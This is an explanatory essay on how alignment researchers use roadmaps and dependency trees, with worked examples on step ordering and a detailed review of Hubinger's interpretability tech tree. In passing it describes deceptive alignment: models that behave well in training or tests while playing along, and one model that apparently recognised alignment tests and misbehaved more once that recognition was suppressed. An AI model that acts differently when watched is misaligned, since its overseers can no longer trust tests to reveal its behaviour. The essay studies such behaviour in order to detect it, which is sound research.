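# Research roadmaps and dependency trees in AI alignment: how they are used and how well they have held up

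## What research roadmaps and dependency trees are

A research roadmap is a plan listing the results that researchers in a field want, roughly in the order they expect to need them, usually with dates. A dependency tree is a diagram of such results in which an arrow from one to another means researchers need the first before they can get the second. High-technology industries have used roadmaps since the 1960s. More recently, people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, have made both roadmaps and dependency trees.

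Alignment researchers want roadmaps and dependency trees partly because much of their work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so they cannot simply try a method and see whether it works. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that laying out the whole route to a goal helps people work out how to reach it and tell how far along they are.

The name "tech tree" comes from games. In Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois traces it to the 1980 board game *Civilization* and to Sid Meier's 1991 video game, in which each discovery unlocks further ones. He adds that the proper mathematical term is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that every link has a direction, and "acyclic" means that following the links never leads back to the starting point. "Tree" is a loose word for this because one item can descend from several others,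 as the punch card does in his history from both paper and the musical organ.

### Trees, capabilities and dates

Suppose a coastal country with no weather service wants to warn its ports of storms a day ahead. Its scientists draw four nodes, a node being one result, problem or ability in the tree:

- measuring air pressure reliably at one station
- sending readings across the country faster than the weather moves
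- mapping the pressure over the whole country at a given hour
- warning the ports.

The complete dependency tree has an arrow from measuring to the map, another from sending to the map, and a third from the map to the warning. Sending is the least obvious node, but Fortier-Dubois notes that weather forecasting was not possible before the telegraph, because older ways of sending news were too slow compared with the movement of air masses.

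It is also a capability tree, meaning that each node is something the scientists will be able to do, rather than a task such as stringing telegraph wire to twelve ports. If somebody invents radio, the wire becomes pointless, but the country still needs fast messages, so the tree still applies. In AI, the Foresight Institute's *AI Tech Tree Launch* introduced a map of technical paths toward secure and beneficial AI. Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees* describes how the map breaks five goals, including privacy-preserving collaboration and aligned AI agents, into concrete technical capabilities, and lists the labs and companies working on each.

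The four nodes become a roadmap when the scientists add dates, measures or responsible people. For example, they might specify that the instrument-maker will equip twelve stations by next spring and that the service will catch four storms in five by the year after. *Roadmapping Roadmapping* (Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes roadmaps from most other strategy tools by their explicit use of time, and repeats an earlier definition of a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". The Government Office for Science's *The role of Roadmapping in the Futures Toolkit* (2019) gives a plainer version, in which planners plot on a timeline what they need to do, why, and how.

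Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, uses "roadmap" more broadly, to cover surveys of who is working on what, estimates of what a grant might achieve, and "technical roadmaps" that list every conceivable route to a goal and the limits on each. Many of these documents have no dates, so although they may be useful, they can't be judged by whether they are on schedule.

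### What an arrow can mean

Suppose the scientists add balloon flight to their drawing, with an arrow to the pressure map, because balloonists learn a lot about the upper air. They also put a ten-day forecast at the very bottom, because it looks much harder than a one-day warning. The drawing now mixes three claims that look much alike: that one thing is strictly required for another, that it would help, and that people merely expect it to come earlier.

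The scientists think that good day-ahead warnings strictly require fast messages, so a single case of such warnings being issued without them would prove the arrow false. A falling barometer on the harbour wall gives warning without any messages, but only a few hours ahead, so whether the arrow holds depends on how precisely the scientists have defined the node it points to. If the arrow does hold, better maps won't produce the warning while messages travel by horse, and somebody needs to work on making messages faster.

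Having a required item does not guarantee that the next one will follow. Hourglasses need blown glass, which glassmakers in the Middle East had about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois could find is an Italian painting from 1338, some thirteen centuries later.

Balloon flight is helpful but not necessary. The history of the film camera includes a similar arrow. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the turning mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that took pictures in quick succession. That camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which in turn probably inspired the movie camera that came out of Thomas Edison's laboratory in 1891. This history doesn't show that cinema required the revolver, because a historical tree records only the route inventors took and leaves out the others they could have taken. A planner considering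 a helpful node such as balloon flight needs to judge whether it will save more time than it takes. A country short of money might sensibly skip it.

The ten-day forecast is at the bottom because the scientists expect to get it last. Its position doesn't determine what anyone should work on first, so a researcher with a good idea for the forecast can start right away.

Hubinger's tree separates these meanings better than most. He uses arrows only for what he sees as required, and warns that a node may be lower on the page only because it is harder. One of his requirements is almost a matter of logic, because understanding how an AI model changes during training requires being able to understand it at at least one moment of training. Elsewhere he is guessing about effort. He thinks the most achievable way to check a whole model for some property is to first develop tools that remain accurate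 after a model has been trained on their output, but he describes another possible path and thinks people can make progress on the check directly.

He concludes from the required arrows that really solving the lowest levels is probably the most important work for now. This advice depends on how strict those requirements are, but he also expects researchers to solve parts of different levels in different orders, so that the dependencies "won't truly be clean". He falls back on expecting progress on lower levels to speed up progress on higher ones. That may well be right, but if the lower levels are only helpful and not required, researchers have much less reason to stay away from the higher levels.

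The same caution applies to a popular way of choosing projects. Marblestone suggests valuing a bottleneck by how many other advances would follow from removing it. Counting the downstream nodes is a fair start when the arrows mark strict requirements, although each node may need other things as well. If the arrows only mark what would help, the count also includes results that people would have reached without removing the bottleneck.

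### Sorting is not ordering

Many branching diagrams contain no claims about order. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is a yearly survey of the field, and its 2025 edition arranges about 70 research agendas in a tree. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda is a cluster of work with similar methods or aims, or sometimes just shared leaders and collaborators, and the same paper or person can appear in several places. A line from a heading down to an agenda means that the agenda belongs to that category, not that the heading has to come first.

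An easy way to tell the two apart is to redraw the tree and see whether the new version implies anything different about the research. Between 2024 and 2025 the reviewers changed their top-level split from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" work, which deals with a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" work, which looks inside the model. The change didn't make any agenda easier or harder. But if the weather scientists had erased the arrow from fast messages to the map, they would have been making a claim about the world, quite possibly a false one.

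A classification can still help a planner, since it shows where many people are working and where hardly anyone is. Readers sometimes mistakenly assume that work should start at the top of such a tree.

### Planning backward and planning forward

People can build a dependency tree from either end. When backchaining, they start from the goal and work out what it requires, then what each of those things requires, until they reach something a person could start on this week. When working forward, they start from what is already possible (for example, the country has excellent barometers) and look for what else they could do with it.

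Backchaining works best when planners know the hard limits of their subject. Effective Thesis' *Roadmapping research*, a guide for students, uses the example of recording every nerve cell in a mammal's brain, millisecond by millisecond, without damaging the brain. The planner lists candidate methods, including magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound, and identifies the physical limits on each, such as how fast sound travels in the brain or how much tissue a device can push aside before it does harm. The planner then looks for ways around those limits. This makes it possible to rule out some methods before anyone has built anything.

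AI offers much less of this. Marblestone says that a roadmap to playing the board game Go at a human level would have been hard to draw in advance, because nobody knew what a solution needed to contain. He adds that intelligence does not yet have a "physics" as electromagnetism does. The arrows in an alignment tree therefore tend to be based on informed guesses about what a solution will look like.

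Planning backward can also fail when there are too many possible routes to the goal. A chess player starts by building a general advantage and works back from a particular checkmate only in the endgame, because at the first move there are too many possible mates and too many ways to reach each one.

Some researchers object to research roadmaps altogether. In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a Google DeepMind team, one researcher wrote that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand what good the most important breakthroughs will do, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. These examples are somewhat selective, since they leave out the curious people who found nothing. But the objection is strong against dependency trees that cover areas where the necessary concepts are missing, because a tree can't include ideas nobody has had yet.

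The DeepMind team starts from a distant goal and works backward only until it reaches a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. It then works forward on that task. The team also leaves room for exploration, provided that researchers check now and then whether it is proving useful.

### The AI background

Most published alignment trees concern neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer is made of small units called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Developers train a network instead of writing the rules it follows. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until its outputs score well. The trained network can then do many things without anyone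 knowing how it does them.

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained network and why. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes it as making sense of the tens of thousands of numbers an AI system uses to process information and decide what to do. Researchers look in those numbers for features, which are concepts or properties the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable operation, such as detecting that a phrase has begun to repeat and completing it as before.

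Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network overlaps unrelated features so that it can store more features than it has neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a few active features at a time.

Researchers have simpler tools for a concept they already have in mind. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the concept is present. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes how Anthropic used one on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The model had misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted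 a vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

That episode comes close to deceptive alignment, the worry behind much of this planning, in which a model behaves well in training because it understands the training and is playing along. Hubinger distinguishes this from the ability to lie. A deceptively aligned model might misbehave only in situations that its testers find very hard to simulate, so good behaviour in tests would not show that it is aligned. He therefore puts great weight on tools for examining a model's internals.

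### Three questions to ask of a plan

Readers can judge a research plan by whether its stated prerequisites were real, whether people met its dates, and whether it changed what people worked on. Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

The weather service might get its telegraph ten years late and find that it could do nothing without it, in which case the tree was right and the schedule was badly wrong. Or it might meet every date because the instrument-maker was going to equip those stations anyway, so the plan made no difference. The worst case is a mistaken plan that people follow. If the scientists had drawn balloon flight as strictly required, a generation of physicists might have gone up in balloons while a neighbouring country issued warnings from the ground.

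The questions also need different evidence. One clear case of researchers reaching a node without its supposed prerequisite is enough to refute a strict arrow. An arrow that marks earlier work as merely helpful is harder to judge, because one has to compare how long the later work took with and without that help. Dates, where a tree includes them, are the easiest to check, as long as the planners wrote down what would count as success. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which publishes roadmaps such as *Engineering Biology for Space Health* (2024), has reviewed the short-term milestones of its 2019 roadmap in this way.

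Influence is the hardest to establish because it depends on what people would have done without the plan, which nobody can observe. Indirect signs include shifts in funding or a team dropping a project. Phaal and colleagues call roadmapping simple in principle but notoriously hard to keep going across an organisation, and they list direct links to investment decisions among the conditions for success. Most alignment trees are published without such a link, and other researchers are free to ignore them.

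## What the logic of prerequisites says about the order of work

When a goal requires all of several nodes, and the nodes are independent (success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another), the chance of reaching them all is the product of their separate chances. If two nodes each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of reaching both is 81%, and each additional node lowers it further.

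Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, uses this kind of reasoning to criticise the safety plan that Google published in April 2025. He thinks it was the best plan from any leading AI company, but he lists eight conditions that it depends on:

- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without very large jumps.
- When stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
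- Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has any.
- Developers can align the AI that helps them with alignment research, or can easily spot that it is misaligned, or don't need it to be aligned.
- Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research, even if other uses are more profitable.
- An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not threaten human survival.
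- An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens writes that the whole plan fails if any one of these conditions fails. He gives no percentages, but if the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of succeeding. At 80% each, the plan's chance would be 17%. For the plan to have a 90% chance, each condition would need a chance of nearly 99%.

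His remedy is a "breadth-first" plan, in which a second action works even if the first one's condition is false, and a third works even if both conditions are false. Three independent routes with a 60% chance each give a 94% chance that at least one works. Google's plan has some of this breadth. The fifth condition can be met in any of three ways, and Google intends both to stop its models from pursuing harmful goals and to limit the damage if one does so anyway.

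### Objections to multiplying the chances

The eight conditions are not independent. For example, if developers have aligned the AI that helps with their research, that AI is much less likely to threaten human survival, so the seventh condition adds little risk.

Relationships between the conditions can greatly change the chance that all eight hold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case each condition holds 98% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case each holds 18% of the time. Each condition still has a 90% chance on its own, but the chance that all eight hold is 77%, rather than the 43% it would be if they were independent. Eight conditions at 90% each could all hold with any probability from 20% to 90%, depending on how they are related.

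Backups are also less valuable when their failures are correlated. If the three 60% routes would all fail for the same reason, having three is no better than having one. So Dickens's proposal depends on finding routes that rely on different conditions, which is harder than listing more routes. One commenter doubted that a breadth-first plan could exist at all, because he expected people to need a chain of AIs in which each one reliably aligns its successor, and such a chain fails if any link fails.

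People also repair plans midway. If Google could fix half of the failures in the 90% example, each condition would have a 95% chance of being met and the plan a 66% chance of succeeding. But repairs take time. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Mowshowitz agrees that Google should mostly plan for gradual progress, but wants it to decide in advance what to do if an experiment produces a huge jump. People would need to know who can raise the alarm and what happens next.

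A more general objection is that a long enough list of required stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* takes its main example from the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave about 75%.

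Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people tend to make with such lists. They estimate the chance of a late stage without imagining that all the earlier stages have gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the total, even if it was almost certain to succeed. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, adds that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth of Silver's stages that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place and so was not a prerequisite after all.

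Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way, which seems too strong. Multiplying is correct as long as each chance is conditional on the earlier successes. A commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, as saying that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite mistake. Somebody who lists ten independent ways for a thing to happen, and gives each only a 10% chance, arrives at 65% overall.

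The 43% is therefore not much use as a forecast of how Google's plan will turn out. Dickens's list is more useful for finding the conditions that seem weakest and have no backup.

### Which required step to do first

When a project needs several steps, a team that starts with the easy ones will have mostly wasted that work if a harder step turns out to be impossible.

Suppose a project needs all three of the steps below, and the team can do them in any order but stops as soon as one fails. Time is measured in months of the team's work.

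| Step | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of failure ÷ cost | Chance of success ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the order B, A, C, the team always works on B for 4 months. It goes on to A only half the time, which adds 1 month on average. It reaches C only if both B and A succeed, which happens 45% of the time and adds an average of 4.5 months. The project therefore takes 9.5 months on average. In the order C, A, B, the average is 10 + 1.2 + 2.16, or 13.36 months. Starting with the easiest step (A, B, C) takes an average of 10.1 months. The project has a 27% chance of success in all three orders.

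The average total cost is lowest when the team does the steps in order of chance of failure per unit of cost, highest first. Suppose two neighbouring steps, *i* and *j*, have costs *c*, chances of success *p* and chances of failure *q* = 1 − *p*. Doing *i* first costs *c*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*c*ⱼ on average, and doing *j* first costs *c*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ*c*ᵢ. The first sum is smaller exactly when *q*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is larger than *q*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ. Swapping neighbours doesn't change the average spending on any other step, so the team can start from any order and lower the total with each swap of an out-of-order pair until the steps are sorted.

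*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on how to find out cheaply whether a system works by testing its parts, and gives this as one of the basic results. *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource* (Coolen, Wei and colleagues) states it as a theorem about research and development.

The order can also determine whether a project is worth starting. If success is worth 40 months of work, a 27% chance of success is worth 10.8 months. That is more than the 9.5 months of work in the best order but less than the 13.36 in the worst.

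Nobody knows these chances precisely, but the rule often gives the same answer over a wide range of guesses. In the example, B should come first as long as its chance of failure is above 20%.

The calculation assumes that a step fails only at its end. If failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during the work, the team should instead sort the steps by −ln(*p*) divided by the time each takes. This gives the same order here, although A and C are nearly tied.

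Teams can save even more time by running a small test of a step before carrying it out. Suppose a one-month pilot would show for certain whether C can work. Running the pilot first reduces the average time spent on the project from 9.5 months to 6.7. Real pilots are less reliable, but many take much less than a tenth of the work of the full job.

A pilot can even test a node before its prerequisites exist. The coastal country's scientists can't issue storm warnings until they have fast messages, but they can ask every station to mail in its readings, draw the maps weeks late, and check whether those maps would have predicted the storms. If the maps would have failed, the country can avoid paying for the telegraph.

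Doing one step at a time saves work but is slower. If three teams started A, B and C together and all stopped at the first failure, they would do 12.3 months of work on average instead of 9.5, but a successful project would take 10 months instead of 16. *Managing technology risk in R&D project planning*, a working paper that takes drug development as its example, discusses this trade-off. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon may well prefer to do the extra work and finish earlier.

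### Alternatives and arrows

If any one of the three steps would be enough, the team should instead start with the one that has the highest chance of success per month of work. A now comes first, followed by B and C, and the work takes 2.9 months on average. In the order C, B, A, it would take 12. Coolen and colleagues add that an alternative is worth trying only if its cost divided by its chance of success is less than the payoff. C takes 10 months and has a 60% chance of success, so it's worth trying only if success is worth more than about 17 months of work.

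Many research projects combine the two cases, with several required parts and several ways to attempt each part. A plan that responds to results may then be better than any fixed list. In one example from Coolen and colleagues, a project has two required parts and pays 13 if both succeed. Each part has a cheap method that costs 1 and a backup that costs 3, and each method has a 50% chance of working. The best plan is to try both cheap methods, give up if both fail, and try the backup for the failed part if only one fails. This earns 3.0 on average, while the best fixed list earns about 2.94.

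That difference is tiny, but they also found a project on which the best responsive plan earned 1.18 and no fixed list did better than not starting. A roadmap that gives only a sequence leaves out when to switch and when to stop.

Prerequisites make the ordering problem harder because they rule out some orders. Suppose the team must finish C before it can start B. Under the simple rule, the team would start with A, which has a higher failure chance per month than C. The order would then be A, C, B, with an average cost of 13.16. The order C, B, A has a lower average cost, 13.0, because finishing C first lets the team move on to B, the step most worth testing early.

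With many steps and arrows, finding the best order can be very hard. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) shows that scheduling a project that ends at its first failure is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ünlüyurt reports a similar result for steps whose outcomes are correlated, even without arrows, and also reports a method for finding an order that never costs more than four times the optimum.

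Even in small cases, a mistaken arrow can add months of work. Every step on the diagram was necessary, but if the team could have done B before C, the planners were wrong about the order, and the arrow raised the team's average time from 9.5 months to 13.0.

### When the goal will be reached

To estimate dates, planners need to know how long each node takes and which nodes have to wait for others. Suppose the coastal country needs 12 months to equip its weather stations and 30 months to build the telegraph. It can do both at once, and then needs 6 months to learn to draw reliable maps and 2 to set up the warnings, so it can finish in 38 months at the earliest. The telegraph, the maps and the warnings form the critical path, which is the longest chain of work in which each item has to wait for the one before. A month's delay to the telegraph would delay the warnings by a month. The stations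 could be finished 18 months late without delaying the warnings, so hiring more instrument-makers to equip them faster would not make the warnings available any sooner.

The US Navy developed a method called PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) in the late 1950s to deal with uncertain durations. For each task, planners give an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time, and then calculate

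expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6.

If the telegraph would take 20 months at best, 27 most likely and 64 at worst, its expected time under PERT is 32 months. The most likely time is too low an estimate because a project usually has more room to run late than to finish early. PERT estimates the standard deviation as one sixth of the gap between best and worst, about 7 months here.

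Dates calculated in this way are still optimistic when branches join, because the next step has to wait for the slowest one. If two independent branches each have an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that both are is only 64%. With five such branches, the chance that all are on time is 33%. Similarly, if two independent branches are each equally likely to take 10 or 14 months, each takes 12 months on average, but the slower of the two takes 13 on average. The standard PERT calculation misses this effect because it adds up expected times along the single longest path.

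A bigger problem in research is that some steps never succeed, which the PERT formula doesn't account for. De Reyck and Leus note that project planners have typically ignored this possibility and planned only for success. If a project has a 27% chance of success, its estimated completion date applies only to the 27% of cases in which it succeeds.

### What a false prerequisite costs

Suppose a goal needs only B and C, which together have a 30% chance of success, but the planners wrongly believe that it also needs D, which would take 5 months and has a 30% chance of success. The goal then appears to have only a 9% chance, which might put off a funder.

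If the project goes ahead, the ordering rule makes the mistake worse. D has a higher failure chance per month than B (0.14 versus 0.125), so the team starts with D. Seven times in ten, D fails and the team gives up without trying B and C, which would have been enough. On average, the team works for 7.7 months for a 9% chance of success. Working on B and C alone would have taken 9 months on average and given a 30% chance. Many interpretability researchers thought they had to untangle superposition before they could do much else, which may have been the same kind of mistake.

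If a team doubts that an arrow marks a real prerequisite, it can leave that node until last. Suppose there is an even chance that the goal requires D, and the team can do B and C first. If both work, it checks whether it has reached the goal, and turns to D only if it hasn't. This gives a 19.5% chance of success and takes 9.75 months on average. The team's chances more than double, for about two more months of work. But the team must first mark the arrow as doubtful, and a diagram in which every arrow looks the same doesn't help it do so.

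Planners can also leave out a node that the goal requires. If D is necessary and nobody has thought of it, the planners will believe their chance of success is 30% when it is 9%, and no calculation on the tree will reveal the error.

Some planners add an entry for "something else goes wrong". Jeff Kaufman did this when he estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He later removed most of the probability he had given that entry, because discussing the estimate with others had made him more confident that his list was complete. An entry like this is better than none, but planners have to estimate its probability from something outside the tree, such as how often similar plans have run into surprises.

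### The case against planning from objectives

Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that ambitious goals can prevent people from finding the steps that lead to them. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago. That person would probably not have started by researching vacuum tubes, although the first computers relied on them. Someone working backward from the goal of a computer would have had no reason to include vacuum tubes in a dependency tree.

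The book grew out of experiments with computer programs. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their program scored each network in a population of 250 and bred new ones from the high scorers, with small random changes. In some runs, a network scored well if the robot finished close to the exit. In others they used novelty search, which ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of an end point *x* was its average distance from the *k* nearest end points, μ₁ to μₖ, that robots had already reached:

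ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)].

They set *k* to 15 and used the squared distance between end points. They also tried choosing the parents at random. These are the shares of runs in which a robot reached the exit:

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
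| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search was also about three times as fast, needing 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the exit. The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the only way through first leads away from it. Robots rewarded for closeness got stuck in the dead ends. In another experiment, two-legged robots rewarded for new ways of moving walked 4.04 metres on average, while those rewarded for distance walked 2.88.

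The result on the hard maze shows that closeness to the goal can be a worse guide than no guide at all. In dependency-tree terms, the measure of progress rewarded nodes that did not lead to the goal. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, makes the same criticism of evolutionary algorithms that optimize toward a target, because the intermediate steps often do not resemble the target.

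This may not apply to research, though. Lehman and Stanley could run up to 250,000 trials in each attempt because simulating a robot takes very little computing power, while a research team might manage a few dozen serious projects. They also had an obvious way to measure how different two robots were. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), finding such a measure is the hardest part of the method. It's unclear how to measure the difference between two ideas in alignment.

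The bottom row of the table matters even more. With two walls missing, a robot could wander into empty space and keep finding new places to stop, and novelty search did hardly better than aiming for the exit. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) recommends novelty search as an inspiration for automated science partly because the space of possible hypotheses has no bounds, but the method did badly in this experiment when the space was unbounded.

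Some recent supporters make a weaker claim. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares research by AI agents to fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to software and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. This argument applies only after somebody has chosen a research problem and a way to describe possible solutions, and choosing the problem is a large part of an alignment tree's purpose.

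Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. They suggest using it to find rough solutions, then using an ordinary objective to improve them. *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system that coordinates many AI agents working on one problem, similarly divides them into "explorers" and "optimizers". The coordinating agent has to keep the ideas diverse and put more effort into promising ones, but it is not allowed to tell the other agents what to work on.

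Evidence from human laboratories also supports some exploration. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how structural biology labs divided their resources among more than 300,000 projects, each an attempt to find the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. In simulations without exploration, the labs produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations. The labs knew exactly what would count as success, so this is an argument for trying uncertain projects and learning from them while keeping the same objective.

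## The trees and plans that alignment researchers have published

When Hubinger published *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* in June 2022, researchers could explain only small pieces of AI models. He thought that developers who can't see how training changes a model's internals have to get them right on the first attempt, and that people rarely get anything right the first time. He considered interpretability tools the hardest to replace, and the least likely to appear by default, of everything he expected a good outcome to require.

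### Hubinger's eight levels

The tree has two axes. One is how much of a model researchers can understand. In best-case transparency, they pick one part and explain it, for example by showing that a particular neuron detects cats. In worst-case transparency, they can settle whether a property exists anywhere in the model. Hubinger writes the difference as

is_cat_detector(neuron_8_10) versus ∃*n*: is_cat_detector(*n*),

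where ∃*n* means "there is some neuron *n*". A single example proves the second statement true, but proving it false means ruling out every neuron. Safety mostly depends on negative answers of this kind, because developers want to know that no part of the model is dangerous.

The other axis is training. Researchers might understand a finished model, or understand how training produced it, or have tools that stay accurate after developers have trained the model on the tools' output. Hubinger expects progress along this axis to be easier. He numbers the levels roughly in order of difficulty:

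| | Some parts of the model (best case) | The whole model, if it is not deceptive (worst case) | The whole model, even if it is deceptive (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a trained model | 1 | 4 | treated as part of 7 |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Have tools that survive training on their output | 3 | 6 | 8 |

At level 1, researchers can explain most of the main parts of most trained models. Hubinger thought the only obstacle was scale. More people using existing methods might be able to do this for a few important models, but explaining any new model quickly would take a lot of automation. Level 1 would not reliably reveal deceptive alignment, which could be in a part nobody has explained or in how several well-understood parts work together.

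At level 2, researchers can also explain why those parts developed. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had recently found an example in transformers, the standard design for language models. Nearly all transformers suddenly learn during training to continue repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B".

Level 3 requires tools that stay accurate when developers train a model against them. Suppose the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tools stop showing this. At level 3, the model has stopped caring about the coins. Without level 3, it may have learned to represent the goal in a way that the tools miss. Hubinger described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent" and suggested a small first experiment. Researchers could take a measure that usually identifies the parts of a model that copy text, train a small model until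 all the relevant parts score as copiers, and check whether it now only copies or does something else that the measure misses.

Level 4 lets researchers answer questions about an entire model, such as whether it has learned a certain fact or contains a process that searches for ways to reach a goal. The tools only have to work on models that ordinary training produces, and developers may choose designs that are easier to interpret. At Level 5, researchers can also explain why the model developed such properties.

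At level 6, Hubinger would start to think that solving alignment was solidly within reach, because developers could reliably train in the properties they want. The tools at this level still fail on a model that is already deceptive, so he would use them to keep the model from becoming deceptive. For example, developers might prevent the model from planning far ahead. This works only if deception requires long plans, and Hubinger notes that a model with short plans might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

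At level 7, researchers can detect deception as it develops, and at level 8 they can train it away. He expects level 7 to be harder than level 6 because the tools have to withstand a model that may be as clever as a person and could decide to behave well until something very strange happens. At level 6, they have to withstand the training procedure, which changes a model in small steps that researchers might be able to follow. He admits there is a case for the opposite ranking, since the training procedure has more direct access to the model's internals and uses far more computing power.

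The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, and they can't show whether a model is deceptive, so nobody could safely rely on them alone.

### How strict the arrows are

Hubinger's arrows mark what is necessary but not by itself enough, and he gives quite different reasons for different arrows:

| Arrow | How sure he is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | a "hard dependency" | following a model's changes requires understanding it at some moment |
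| 2 and 4 → 5 | true by definition | level 5 combines the two |
| 1 → 4 | "clearly" necessary | people who can't explain one part will easily fool themselves about the whole |
| 3 → 6 | "clearly" necessary | the same reasoning, applied to tools that survive training |
| 2 → 3 | he expects it | researchers need to tell whether a training step made the model clearer or exploited a flaw in the tools |
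| 3 → 4 | a guess about the easiest route | developers could train a model to be transparent everywhere and then check it |

The top two rows are very hard to dispute, but the arrow from level 1 to level 4 is much easier to doubt. Hubinger supports the arrow by pointing out that researchers could explain more and more parts until they understood the whole model, but this shows only that level 1 is one route to level 4. His worry about people fooling themselves is more serious, though researchers could also guard against that by testing their tools on models whose hidden properties somebody else knows.

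Hubinger recommends auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. He thinks these games are a great way to work directly on level 4 without first finishing levels 1 to 3, because an opponent who can hide the flaw anywhere forces the auditors to consider the whole model. He expects what the auditors learn to help with level 1 too.

He also doesn't think any level is simply solved or unsolved. Each contains many smaller problems, which could have their own tree, and he admits it is very unclear what "really solved" means. This is realistic, but it makes the arrows harder to test. If auditors start finding hidden flaws while most of the model remains unexplained, a critic can call the arrow from level 1 false, and a defender can answer that nobody has really solved level 4. To settle this, someone would have to state in advance how many flaws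 the auditors must find, and in what kinds of model.

### Objections from the first readers

One commenter thought researchers could probably reach level 6 very quickly if they studied only small networks trained on simple images such as handwritten digits. The commenter was unsure how much this would help with language models, or how much work on language models would help with whatever replaces them. Models may grow tenfold, or their design or training procedure may change. The commenter concluded that researchers would have to keep up with new models while advancing through the tree, which could be much harder than a single tree suggests.

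This is a good objection. The coastal country's telegraph stays useful after its scientists improve their barometers, but an explanation of one model's parts may be of little use once developers switch to another design. A planner would then need to know how much of each level still applies, and the tree has no place to record that.

Another commenter disputed the arrows. They did not expect an understanding of training to help much with building tools that survive it, and they expected explanations of single parts to miss most of what makes checking a whole model hard. They proposed different prerequisites, starting with learning to identify parts of a network that affect the rest only through a narrow channel, which would let researchers rule out all other interactions. Researchers would then learn to connect the network's internal structures to the things in the world they represent.

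Hubinger replied that he would be very happy if the post drew responses like this, and he encouraged people to build their own trees so that everyone could compare them. But the two lists of prerequisites were still incompatible, and there was no evidence to decide between them. The best evidence would be a working tool from level 3 or level 4, along with a record of what its inventors had needed to know to build it.

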